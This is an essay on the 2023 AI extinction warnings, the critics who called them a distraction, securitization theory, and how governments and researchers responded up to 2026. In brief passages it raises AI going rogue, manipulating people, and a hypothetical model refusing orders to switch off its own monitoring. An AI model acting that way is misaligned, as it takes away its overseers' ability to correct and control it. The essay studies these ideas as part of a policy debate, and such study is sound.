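# The 2023 argument that AI extinction warnings were a distraction, and how governments responded

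## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the audiences they addressed

In the spring of 2023, scientists and technology executives signed two public letters that presented artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger to humanity. Until OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, the idea that AI might cause human extinction had belonged mostly to a small research field. The humanity-level frame is the view of AI as a threat to the survival of all people, rather than of one country or group. AI ethics researchers, scientific journals, unions and rights groups objected that such talk drew attention from harms already happening (discrimination, wrongful arrest, surveillance, unfair dismissal, disinformation) and served the companies building the technology. These objections together form the distraction critique. Governments were forming their positions on AI in the same months, and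 some adopted the extinction warning while others hedged or rejected it. It is unclear whether the critics were responsible for the hedging.

### A moratorium and a priority

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit whose founders, according to Fortune (2023), include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public, verifiable and binding on every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outsiders would audit compliance. The letter also asked policymakers for new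 regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

A few days later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained the limits of its demand in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Existing products could stay on the market, most research could continue, and "more powerful" could be measured by the amount of computation in a training run. FLI staff had written the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign.

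The letter is dated 22 March 2023. It became public about a week later, earlier than FLI had planned, because someone shared the embargoed text on social media. Some people added false names before FLI tightened its checks. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* counted over 1,100 signatures on the first Tuesday night, including those of Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total has since passed 31,000.

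The letter covered more than extinction. It raised concerns about propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and said decisions about these matters should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Its first footnote begins by citing a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's lead author, the linguist Emily Bender, became one of the sharpest critics of the 2023 warnings.

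The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released its one-sentence statement on 30 May. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed.

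Anyone could check within six months whether the pause letter had worked, because a laboratory either stops training or carries on. The extinction statement was easier to agree to because it set out a priority, with no law, agency or deadline. The heads of companies that FLI wanted to halt training could sign it without halting anything. Supporting one document did not commit a person to the other. Bengio and Russell signed both, but the philosopher Seth Lazar, an early signatory of the pause letter, went on to criticise the extinction statement.

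### From a warning to a matter of security

The theory of securitization, from international relations, fits what the signatories were attempting. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School set it out in a 1998 book, describing securitization as the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a speaker with some authority declares that a threat endangers the existence of a "referent object", the thing to be protected, which is usually a state. The speaker also proposes measures outside the ordinary rules of politics. Until an audience accepts the claim, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

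The theory does not establish whether a danger is real. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism does, yet governments used terrorism to justify suspending civil rights and conducting large-scale surveillance.

The pause letter has more of these parts than the extinction statement. It has speakers, a threat (an "out-of-control race" among laboratories), something to protect (society and humanity) and an exceptional measure (a government ban on a lawful commercial activity). The extinction statement proposes no measure, and its wording is mild for its subject. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish threat language from risk language in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. Threat language describes direct, existential harm and justifies extraordinary defence, while risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precaution, safety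 margins and regulation. "Mitigating the risk of extinction" mixes the two, because extinction is an existential harm and mitigation is ordinary work for regulators. A government could therefore endorse the statement in good faith and then treat AI as a routine regulatory problem.

For most of its history, securitization theory dealt with states that regard one another as threats. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, extended it to macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, such as a civilisation or humanity. They noted that the Copenhagen School had neglected this level partly because audiences for such claims are hard to find at that level.

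Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why these larger attempts so often fail. He defended his dissertation on the subject at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023) and died in a fire in Montreal the following March, days before FLI's letter appeared, so neither letter could have influenced his judgement about AI. Sears compared about ten efforts since the 1940s to have states treat something as a threat to all of humanity. According to *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by a colleague in the field (Belfield, 2023), he classed the great powers as having agreed on extraordinary action over nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not over international control of atomic energy, climate change, a ban on nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss or AI.

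Sears attributes this to rivalry between great powers. Leaders can see a dangerous technology as a threat to everyone, in which case restraint makes sense, or as something a rival might get first. When great powers distrust each other, fear of the rival tends to outweigh fear of the shared danger. He thought which view prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence domestic groups have over the state, and what political leaders believe about the threat.

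Ten cases is a small sample, and some of them could be classified differently. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He would also have included the control of anti-ballistic missiles, a clear case of rivals cooperating. Another difficulty is that Sears was trying to explain why states fail to take extraordinary action. That leaves little room for a danger that ordinary law handles well enough, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that AI belongs in ordinary policymaking.

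Later work still gives rivalry a role, but a more complicated one. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, a study of nuclear risk, Lewis Jones (2025) argues that efforts to protect humanity succeed only when states come to see them as part of their own national interest. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a history of the atomic bomb, puts more weight on early disagreement about the threat itself. Its author's online summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, notes that leading scientists called for international control of atomic energy when the bomb was new. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognised, states had organised themselves around the weapon. On that account, a public quarrel among AI experts in 2023 could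 have done serious harm. A critic would answer that experts should quarrel when they disagree about whether a threat exists.

### Who has to accept the claim

In this theory, a move that the audience rejects remains a move and never licenses the exceptional measure. Scholars disagree about who the audience is, and Floyd collects the main answers in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*. For Wæver, the audience is whoever the speaker has to convince, which varies with the political system and the issue. For Adam Côté, it is whoever can authorise the speaker's view of the problem and make the response legitimate. Floyd prefers to limit the audience to the people addressed, that is, those who are promised protection and those who are warned to stop. She calls anyone who objects or approves on behalf of others a "functional actor".

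These definitions give awkward results when humanity is what needs protecting. Under Floyd's definition, the audience includes everyone alive. It also includes the AI laboratories, as the source of the danger, and the heads of three of them were also among the speakers. Under Côté's, the audience for a moratorium is mainly governments and legislatures, since nobody else can impose one. FLI and the Center for AI Safety were therefore what Floyd calls "requesters", people who ask a more powerful actor to treat something as a security matter.

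The organisers were addressing both experts and the public. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives the aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously, so experts were partly addressing one another. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement that accompanied it, the organisers hoped to bring extinction risk further into the "Overton window", the range of views people can voice in public without seeming extreme. By September 2025 the Future of Life Institute was calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in".

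Experts, the public and governments may respond differently to extinction warnings. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but people who believe this may not want exceptional measures. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* reviews surveys from the Cold War and since, which suggest that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them. Most still did not name it among their country's biggest problems, because it seemed far off and they felt they could do nothing about it.

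Experts and officials can also describe the danger of AI differently. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 documents and statements from American government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and news media. The technical organisations mostly portrayed AI as a danger to humanity, while government bodies spoke either of adversaries or of risks to manage. The sample is small and American, but it shows how officials can accept that AI is a security problem while focusing on protecting the nation rather than humanity.

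Experts who reject a warning can still influence governments. Floyd places academics and think tanks among "epistemic communities", whose approval or objection carries weight because others take it for objective knowledge, whether or not it is. Because there is no past case of extinction by AI to check the warning against, ministers must rely on expert judgment more than usual. Direct experience may also matter. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a theoretical paper on AI and geopolitics, argues that abstract threats meet little resistance unless people have experience that contradicts them. The critics could point to documented failures of systems already in use. These failures are good evidence about those systems but weaker evidence about what later ones might do.

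Experts still have no veto over emergency measures. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15, people in the affected parts of West Africa opposed emergency measures, some violently, but the measures continued. In Britain in 2013, members of parliament who had the Libyan intervention in mind declined to support military action in Syria. According to Floyd, the difference is that a parliament can have formal power to block a measure when the government consults it. Researchers have to persuade someone who has that power.

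### Four claims inside one critique

When the extinction statement came out, Bender replied that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias, as Goudarzi reported the same day. Her reply makes one claim about attention and another about whom the warning serves. Other critics combined more claims. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, object that industry laboratories and safety organisations use "speculative" existential risks to take over decisions that belong to democratic deliberation. They add that this speeds the adoption of military AI under weaker safety standards. The distraction critique contains at least four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

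The attention claim is that concern about extinction reduced the attention, money or lawmaking given to present harms. Someone can believe the pause letter had this effect and still deny that it helped the AI companies, since FLI was asking them to stop work. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, records the claim from people who are relaxed about AI and also from one speaker on the pessimistic side.

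According to the industry-interest claim, extinction talk benefited AI companies, whether or not they intended it to. Someone can accept this claim and still believe the warning, because a firm can profit from saying its product is dangerously powerful even if that is true.

The speculation claim holds that extinction from AI was too hypothetical to guide policy. Someone can accept it and still reject the attention claim, that extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms, by arguing that alarm about AI in general helps people working on those harms. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered some support for this argument when it reported that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the pause letter to urge member states to move faster on AI ethics principles. But FLI had an interest in giving that account, and UNESCO's appeal does not show that any law followed.

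Finally, the exclusion claim is that a narrow group ran the debate and left out the people AI already affects. Sears took this worry seriously, though he had no doubt about the danger. Belfield quotes him reflecting that his own bibliographies were full of "mostly white Anglo men like myself" and asking who defines "humanity", and for what ends. Hobson and Corry (2023) go further in *Existential security*, warning that measures taken in humanity's name could serve the interests of a powerful few posing as humanity.

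### Responses and influence

A government *adopts* the humanity-level frame when it repeats that frame as a priority. Britain, which hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is the obvious candidate. A government *qualifies* the frame when it accepts extinction as a concern only alongside other risks, such as discrimination or disinformation. It *refuses* the frame when it rejects extinction as a basis for policy. Officials who describe AI as a threat to their own nation have not adopted the frame, because their concern is for the nation rather than humanity. Silence is weaker evidence of refusal than a stated objection. Ministers in one government may contradict each other, so the labels fit particular statements better than whole countries.

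A refusal that resembles the critics' position may still owe nothing to them. Four questions help to tell influence from coincidence:

1. *Did the government's position change after the critique?* If officials held the same view before the spring of 2023, the critics cannot have given it to them. A later change is only suggestive, because ChatGPT, the two letters and the critique arrived within months of one another.
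2. *Did officials meet or employ the critics?* Contact opens a route for influence. Officials also consult people whose advice they ignore, and hire people who already agree with them.
3. *Do official texts repeat the critics' arguments?* A mention of bias or misinformation is not enough, since Future of Life Institute listed both among its own concerns. An official who argues that extinction talk itself diverts attention or serves industry is much closer to the critique.
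4. *Would earlier law, industrial interest or rivalry predict the same position anyway?* A government may already have a bill on discriminatory software, or a national AI company it wants to protect. The critique could then have supplied the wording for a choice that had other causes. Sears's thesis makes rivalry a strong competing explanation, because it predicts that great powers that distrust each other will recast the danger in national terms whatever AI ethics researchers publish.

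## Researchers who rejected the pause letter and the extinction statement

The first researchers to reject the pause letter were people whose work it cited. Its first footnote included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper criticised the environmental harm caused by large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, and the biases the models pick up from training text. FLI cited it to support the letter's opening line, which warned that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. Popular Science noted in *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that none of the paper's concerns was about AI being too powerful.

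### The cited authors reply

On 31 March, days after the letter's release, the four responded through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of FLI's proposals, including watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They thought talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and leads people to imagine a sentient being behind machine-made text.

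They also objected to how the letter spread responsibility, because in their view the harms come from people and corporations that choose to deploy automated systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the three harms they considered most pressing: companies exploiting workers and taking data to build products that profit a few, synthetic media damaging the supply of information, and power concentrating in a few hands. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. FLI had written of giving society time to adapt to AI. The four replied that the race towards larger models was not a "preordained path", because companies were choosing it for profit and could choose otherwise.

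Both sides wanted regulation soon, so they were closer on what to do next than their tone suggests. Bender even accepted that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race, and denied only that anyone was building a "digital mind". In their reply, the four rely mostly on the attention and speculation claims, and add the exclusion claim when they refuse to adjust to the priorities of "a few privileged individuals".

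Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI". Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI, and some people suspected Musk of trying to slow a competitor. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, called that idea "hilarious" and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Critics more often said that AI companies benefited. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, argued that exaggerating what language models can do helps companies by making them look like "creators of otherworldly tools".

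The newsletter also objected on practical grounds that a pause on new models would do nothing about models already on the market. Artists whose work had been used to train image generators would still be unpaid, and the workers who had filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour would get no help. One remedy it suggested was to tax AI companies to fund the arts.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whom FLI had also cited, fit neither camp well. She agreed with parts of the letter but disliked how it used her research. She thought it was a mistake to treat existential risk and present-day AI as separate subjects. She had argued in her work that existing AI could worsen existential dangers such as climate change and nuclear war by influencing the decisions people make about them. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence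 to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

Tegmark defended the citations by saying that citing someone means only that they endorse the sentence in question. That is a weak defence of this footnote, because the sentence was about "human-competitive intelligence", an idea the four rejected. FLI responded better to the charge of indifference. In its FAQ, it acknowledged discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and environmental damage, and thanked the scholars who had exposed them. But an organisation can care about present harms and still draw attention away from them, so the FAQ does not settle whether FLI did so.

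### Critics who called the danger a fantasy

Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute published *No need to wait for the future* in mid-May, after Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about AI and before the extinction statement came out. They denied that AI was on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence, "assuming such a thing is even possible". They called the warnings science fiction "dressed up as science" and argued that dwelling on imagined catastrophes diverts attention from real ones. They did not address the AI companies' motives. As examples of real problems, they noted that a recruitment program may favour men for computing jobs because most of the computer experts in its data are men, and that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had to ban ChatGPT's answers because they looked right but were often wrong.

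Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the extinction statement in VICE's article *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*. She called the danger "very hypothetical" and described the statement as a way for companies such as OpenAI to move public attention from data consent and false output to a story that suits their business. She also objected that it put AI on a level with climate change and pandemics, though the statement's comparison was with pandemics and nuclear war. Bender told VICE that the statement looked like a "media stunt" that made the technology seem more powerful than it was. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Mozilla, asked why a problem should need to threaten extinction before it matters.

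*expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a set of comments the Science Media Centre collected for journalists, shows some of the disagreement among specialists in Britain. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, said there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called the story a distraction technique. She argued that if AI itself is the danger, people will try to hold AI accountable instead of the organisations that build it. Nello Cristianini of Bath thought the statement was well-intentioned but noted that it did not explain how eight billion people would die. He said anyone who saw how this could happen should explain it.

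Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College, asked whether a large number of superintelligent aliens with internet access could find a way to eliminate humanity. Unless someone could prove they couldn't, he thought it prudent to treat the possibility as a threat. He also suspected the companies' motives, warning of "anti-competitive special pleading", but still took the danger seriously. The ten comments were picked for the press and are not a survey, but they show that AI specialists did not uniformly oppose the warning.

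Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made the exclusion claim most forcefully. She had left Google in 2019 after organising staff against a military drone contract. Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker replied in Fast Company (*Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*) that AI's harms already fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers, for whom they may well be existential. She suggested Hinton meant that they were not existential to a rich man with investments in AI. She added that he had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when Google pushed them out.

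Whittaker made this argument more general in an interview with Slate, which Doug Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argued that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that threats to everyone else do not count until then. This is a good argument against postponing action on present harms, but it is weaker against the extinction warning itself, because a danger to all of humanity includes the people she is defending. Hinton used "existential" to describe threats to the species, while Whittaker used it to describe threats to the safety of particular people.

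Her factual case against extinction was weaker. She saw no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness", and said people could still unplug the servers. But a system could cause a disaster without being conscious, as a virus can. Her point about unplugging the servers is more relevant, but the disagreement there is about whether people would notice the danger in time and be willing to act.

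A week after the extinction statement, Whittaker told the news site Context that she thought useful regulation would come from "building power" among the people most at risk. Privacy law could limit the data companies collect, leaving them less to train their models on, and unions could restrict AI at work, as Hollywood's writers and actors were then trying to do.

### Critics who granted the danger but ranked it lower

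Several critics accepted that AI might one day cause extinction but still would not sign. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that people should discuss and mitigate the risk, but that fake content, job losses and concentrated power deserved the highest priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued this position at length in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement appeared. Lazar had signed the earlier pause letter, so it is hard to dismiss the essay as complacent about AI.

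The essay begins with the words "global priority". The three argue that a global priority should be both important and urgent. They accept that the advances of 2023 may have raised the chance of a future system going rogue and wiping out humanity. They then object to the phrase "risk from AI" because it suggests an autonomous machine. They argue that a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could probably do anything a rogue AI could do, and sooner. This seems right for an engineered disease, for example, but less so for dangers that arise only when people can no longer correct a system.

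They also think history suggests that the greatest risks come from people who use a technology to gather wealth and power. In their view, the executives who signed the statement were well placed to do this, and regulation aimed at future rogue systems could entrench them further. They compare the executives to Prometheans who want to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

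Lazar and his co-authors questioned why the signatories were warning about extinction from AI in May 2023. The COVID-19 pandemic was still going on, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had, they thought, very likely begun. They argued that if the signatories believed current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments, and the researchers should call for the systems to be eliminated instead of trying to make them safe. Hardly any signatory was doing this, so Lazar and his co-authors inferred that most believed runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could predict. They concluded that more urgent risks should come first.

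This is the strongest of the 2023 replies, though the inference has a gap. A person can think a danger is ten years away and also that preparing for it takes ten years. An executive may believe, conveniently but not absurdly, that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. The essay's practical advice mostly holds despite this gap. The three recommend building institutions that deal with present harms and can take on new ones, partly because a society that fails to handle the present ones gives little reason for confidence that it will handle the new ones. They also ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such AI systems built, a question that advocates of a pause could raise too.

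All four claims appear in the essay, though in moderate form. It argues that extreme risks should be part of the conversation but "should not dominate it", and that groups that had long warned about AI deserved more attention.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues went further in their Noema magazine essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, arguing that extinction was improbable. Three of the four worked at Mila, the Quebec institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google. Despite the essay's title, they called extinction by a rogue superintelligence "not an impossibility".

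They argue from biology that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. In their view, AI currently does none of these. Humans supply its power, chips and raw materials, it cannot hunt anyone without control of weapons, and humans control its effect on the climate. An AI would need fully automated mines, ships, power plants and chip factories to operate without people. Each step towards that would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene. A superintelligence that still depended on humans would "presumably" want to preserve them.

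That last step is a guess about the motives of a machine that does not exist, although the essay argues against speculation. The checkpoints are a better idea, but they help only if people recognise them and are willing to stop. Richards and colleagues consider the worry that an AI might manipulate people into doing its work, and answer that societies should fight AI-driven scams and misinformation now.

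They also compare the extinction warning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. An expected-value calculation multiplies how bad an outcome is by how probable it is. If the badness is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite result, so extinction outweighs every other concern. The objection works against anyone who reasons that way, but not against someone who thinks the probability is substantial. In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to make one.

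In the rest of the essay, Richards and colleagues made the most developed version of the attention claim. They argued that governments pass only so many laws each year, researchers have limited time, and money goes to whatever society calls a priority. Prioritising extinction could therefore weaken work on known harms, while work on known harms would not weaken efforts against extinction. They gave one concrete example, a rule against the open release of models, which might help contain a rogue AI but hamper transparency and competition. They did not measure how much attention had moved. They did not accuse the signatories of bad faith, and thought most of them were sincere. They also criticised both camps for dividing AI ethics from AI safety. They made a mild version of the exclusion claim, noting that leaders in AI ethics had not signed either document and that the quarrel left out indigenous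 perspectives.

### The charge of ideology

Some critics challenged the beliefs of the people who wrote the warnings. In their reply to the pause letter, the *Stochastic Parrots* authors associated FLI with longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future and the vast number of people who might live in it is a leading moral priority. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of existential risk, told Popular Science that longtermists had created the problem they now feared. Torres said they had presented artificial general intelligence, a machine able to match people at most mental tasks, as "this messianic thing that's going to save humanity". In Torres's account, billionaires believed this, companies began to build what they took for precursors of such a machine, and the speed of that work then frightened the longtermists.

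Gebru and Torres later grouped longtermism with transhumanism, effective altruism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced the group's roots to eugenics. Whittaker made a looser version of this charge in *Open Source* (2026), an interview about the AI industry. She spoke of a "theological concept" of technology and said half the industry was "praying to a sky god that lives on an Nvidia chip".

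The usual answer is that an argument's origin does not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were eugenicists who helped found modern statistics, and their methods for measuring correlation work regardless. People also don't need to be longtermists to fear extinction, which would kill everybody alive today as well as prevent future lives. Thomas came to his worry through aliens on the internet, without appealing to people in the distant future.

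Still, the charge is relevant to how much weight a signature deserves, since governments had to rely on expert judgement. If many signatories got their estimates from the same small circle, several hundred names would represent far fewer independent opinions. Ideology may also explain why someone ranks a remote danger above a present one. To show that either applies, a critic has to look at who signed and why, since the organisers' philosophy alone is not enough evidence. Lazar's move from the pause letter to his essay shows that signatories did not all think alike.

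### Where the critics stood in 2025 and 2026

Three of the best-known critics have not changed their views. In 2025, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book about AI products that its publisher describes as "unreliable, ineffective, unjust and dangerous". The two had already argued in Scientific American that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

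Whittaker now worries about what AI systems can do once people give them control of messages and credit cards. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 she was still talking about power in a few companies' hands and the "pretty profound threat" to privacy, according to The Irish Times' *Rapid growth of AI poses ‘profound’ threat to privacy* (2025). By that November she was using the word "existential" herself, but about the threat to a messaging app. Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, reported her warning about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Encryption protects a message while it travels, but an agent with full access to a phone can read the message before the phone encrypts it or after it decrypts it. In June 2026 she called such access "a kind of a backdoor" and repeated that chatbots "are not conscious beings",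 as The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reported. Her position has changed since her 2023 remark about unplugging the servers, but she has not accepted the extinction warning.

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the industry must slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. All three executives had signed the 2023 statement. Lazar and his co-authors had argued that most signatories were not acting as if the danger were close, and inferred that they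 thought it was distant. That inference is now harder to draw for these three, although asking for a slower pace is well short of shutting down data centres.

Critics of the industry saw nothing new in the change. Lennard (2026) found the timing suspicious in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award, said on 1 October that talk of existential risk was overblown. She argued in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that executives were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves and avoid liability under existing law.

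Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, thought that the heads of AI companies might well be trying to fool the public and that AI might also kill everyone. Few people had argued for both in 2023.

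## What Nature and Science argued, and whether the danger was only speculative

In June 2023 *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Over the following year, scholars writing in *Science* and the *Journal of Medical Ethics* made many of the same complaints but did not call for an end to discussion of extinction. *Nature*'s editorial also contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks", which implied that extinction was too hypothetical to discuss seriously. AI systems have since behaved in ways that bear on that claim.

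### Three journals on extinction talk

In two paragraphs republished by the AI Now Institute, *Nature*'s editors argued that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine pushes countries to compete to develop and control it. They said this benefits technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that a race to build AI weapons was already under way and was raising the risk of catastrophic conflict, which they called "doomsday, perhaps", though not the kind described in the extinction warnings.

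Nature's editors also objected that a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation about AI's risks while other communities were left out. They quoted Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, who said the industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

Both objections are about the effects of talking about extinction, so neither depends on extinction being unlikely. Talk of a real danger can still start an arms race, and a narrow group can still be right about the danger. The argument about competition reverses Sears's view that rivalry stops great powers from acting on a danger to humanity. The editors thought talk of such a danger increases rivalry, and both could be true. But governments also compete over AI because they expect it to bring wealth and military strength, and the editors gave no way to tell how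 much doomsday talk adds to that competition.

Seth Lazar returned to the subject in *Science* that July with Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House science office. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, they noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. Lazar and Nelson worried that people were already setting research priorities around an overly narrow technical agenda. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this approach treats the risks of an AI system as part of the wider social systems around it.

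Suppose a company trains a model to refuse any order to switch off its own monitoring. A technical researcher would test whether it refuses. Someone taking the sociotechnical approach would also ask who is allowed to retrain the model, whether staff under pressure to launch a product might turn the monitoring off themselves, and whether anyone outside the company would find out.

Lazar and Nelson claimed that only this approach could limit the "current and potential dangers" of advanced AI. Their argument was therefore about who gets to define safety, which is close to the exclusion claim. They also allowed for dangers that had not yet appeared, so someone who feared extinction could have agreed with most of their argument.

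Jecker, Atuire and three other bioethicists submitted a longer critique, *AI and the falling sky*, to the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in November 2023, and it appeared online the following April. It retells a Buddhist story in which a hare is hit by a falling fruit, decides the world is ending and starts a stampede that nearly carries all the animals into the sea. Jecker and colleagues argue that extinction makes such good headlines that it distracts from current harms, and that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate on AI ethics. They cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They also point out that about 90 percent of people in Mozambique lack internet access, so the average household there produces no digital data, and AI systems built on such data will not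 reflect its needs.

They mainly propose comparing large risks with one another. They assume that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to threaten human survival, and conclude that the response to AI should be in proportion to the response to these, so halting AI while doing little about nuclear weapons would be inconsistent. They also consider the benefits a halt could prevent, since AI had helped researchers find two new antibiotics, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023. The consistency argument is sound, but a government that neglects drug-resistant infections could also become consistent by doing more about them, without doing any less about AI.

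The 2023 *Nature* poll that Jecker and colleagues cite is weak evidence of how scientists would rank the risk of extinction, because it was about AI in scientific research, where bias and fraud are the obvious worries. They report that most of the 1,600 scientists polled were concerned about near-term problems. For instance, 58 percent said AI tools could entrench bias, and 55 percent said the tools could make fraud easier.

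Jecker and colleagues recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside other urgent concerns, without assuming that longtermism is the best response to it. The headline of the University of Washington's press release, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, fits the *Nature* editorial better than it fits their paper.

### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied to *Nature* within a month, in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). Connelly was then director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Price had been its academic director, so both had a professional stake in the subject. They said they were not taking a side on how dangerous AI is, but they complained that *Nature* had dismissed a danger without the expertise to do so.

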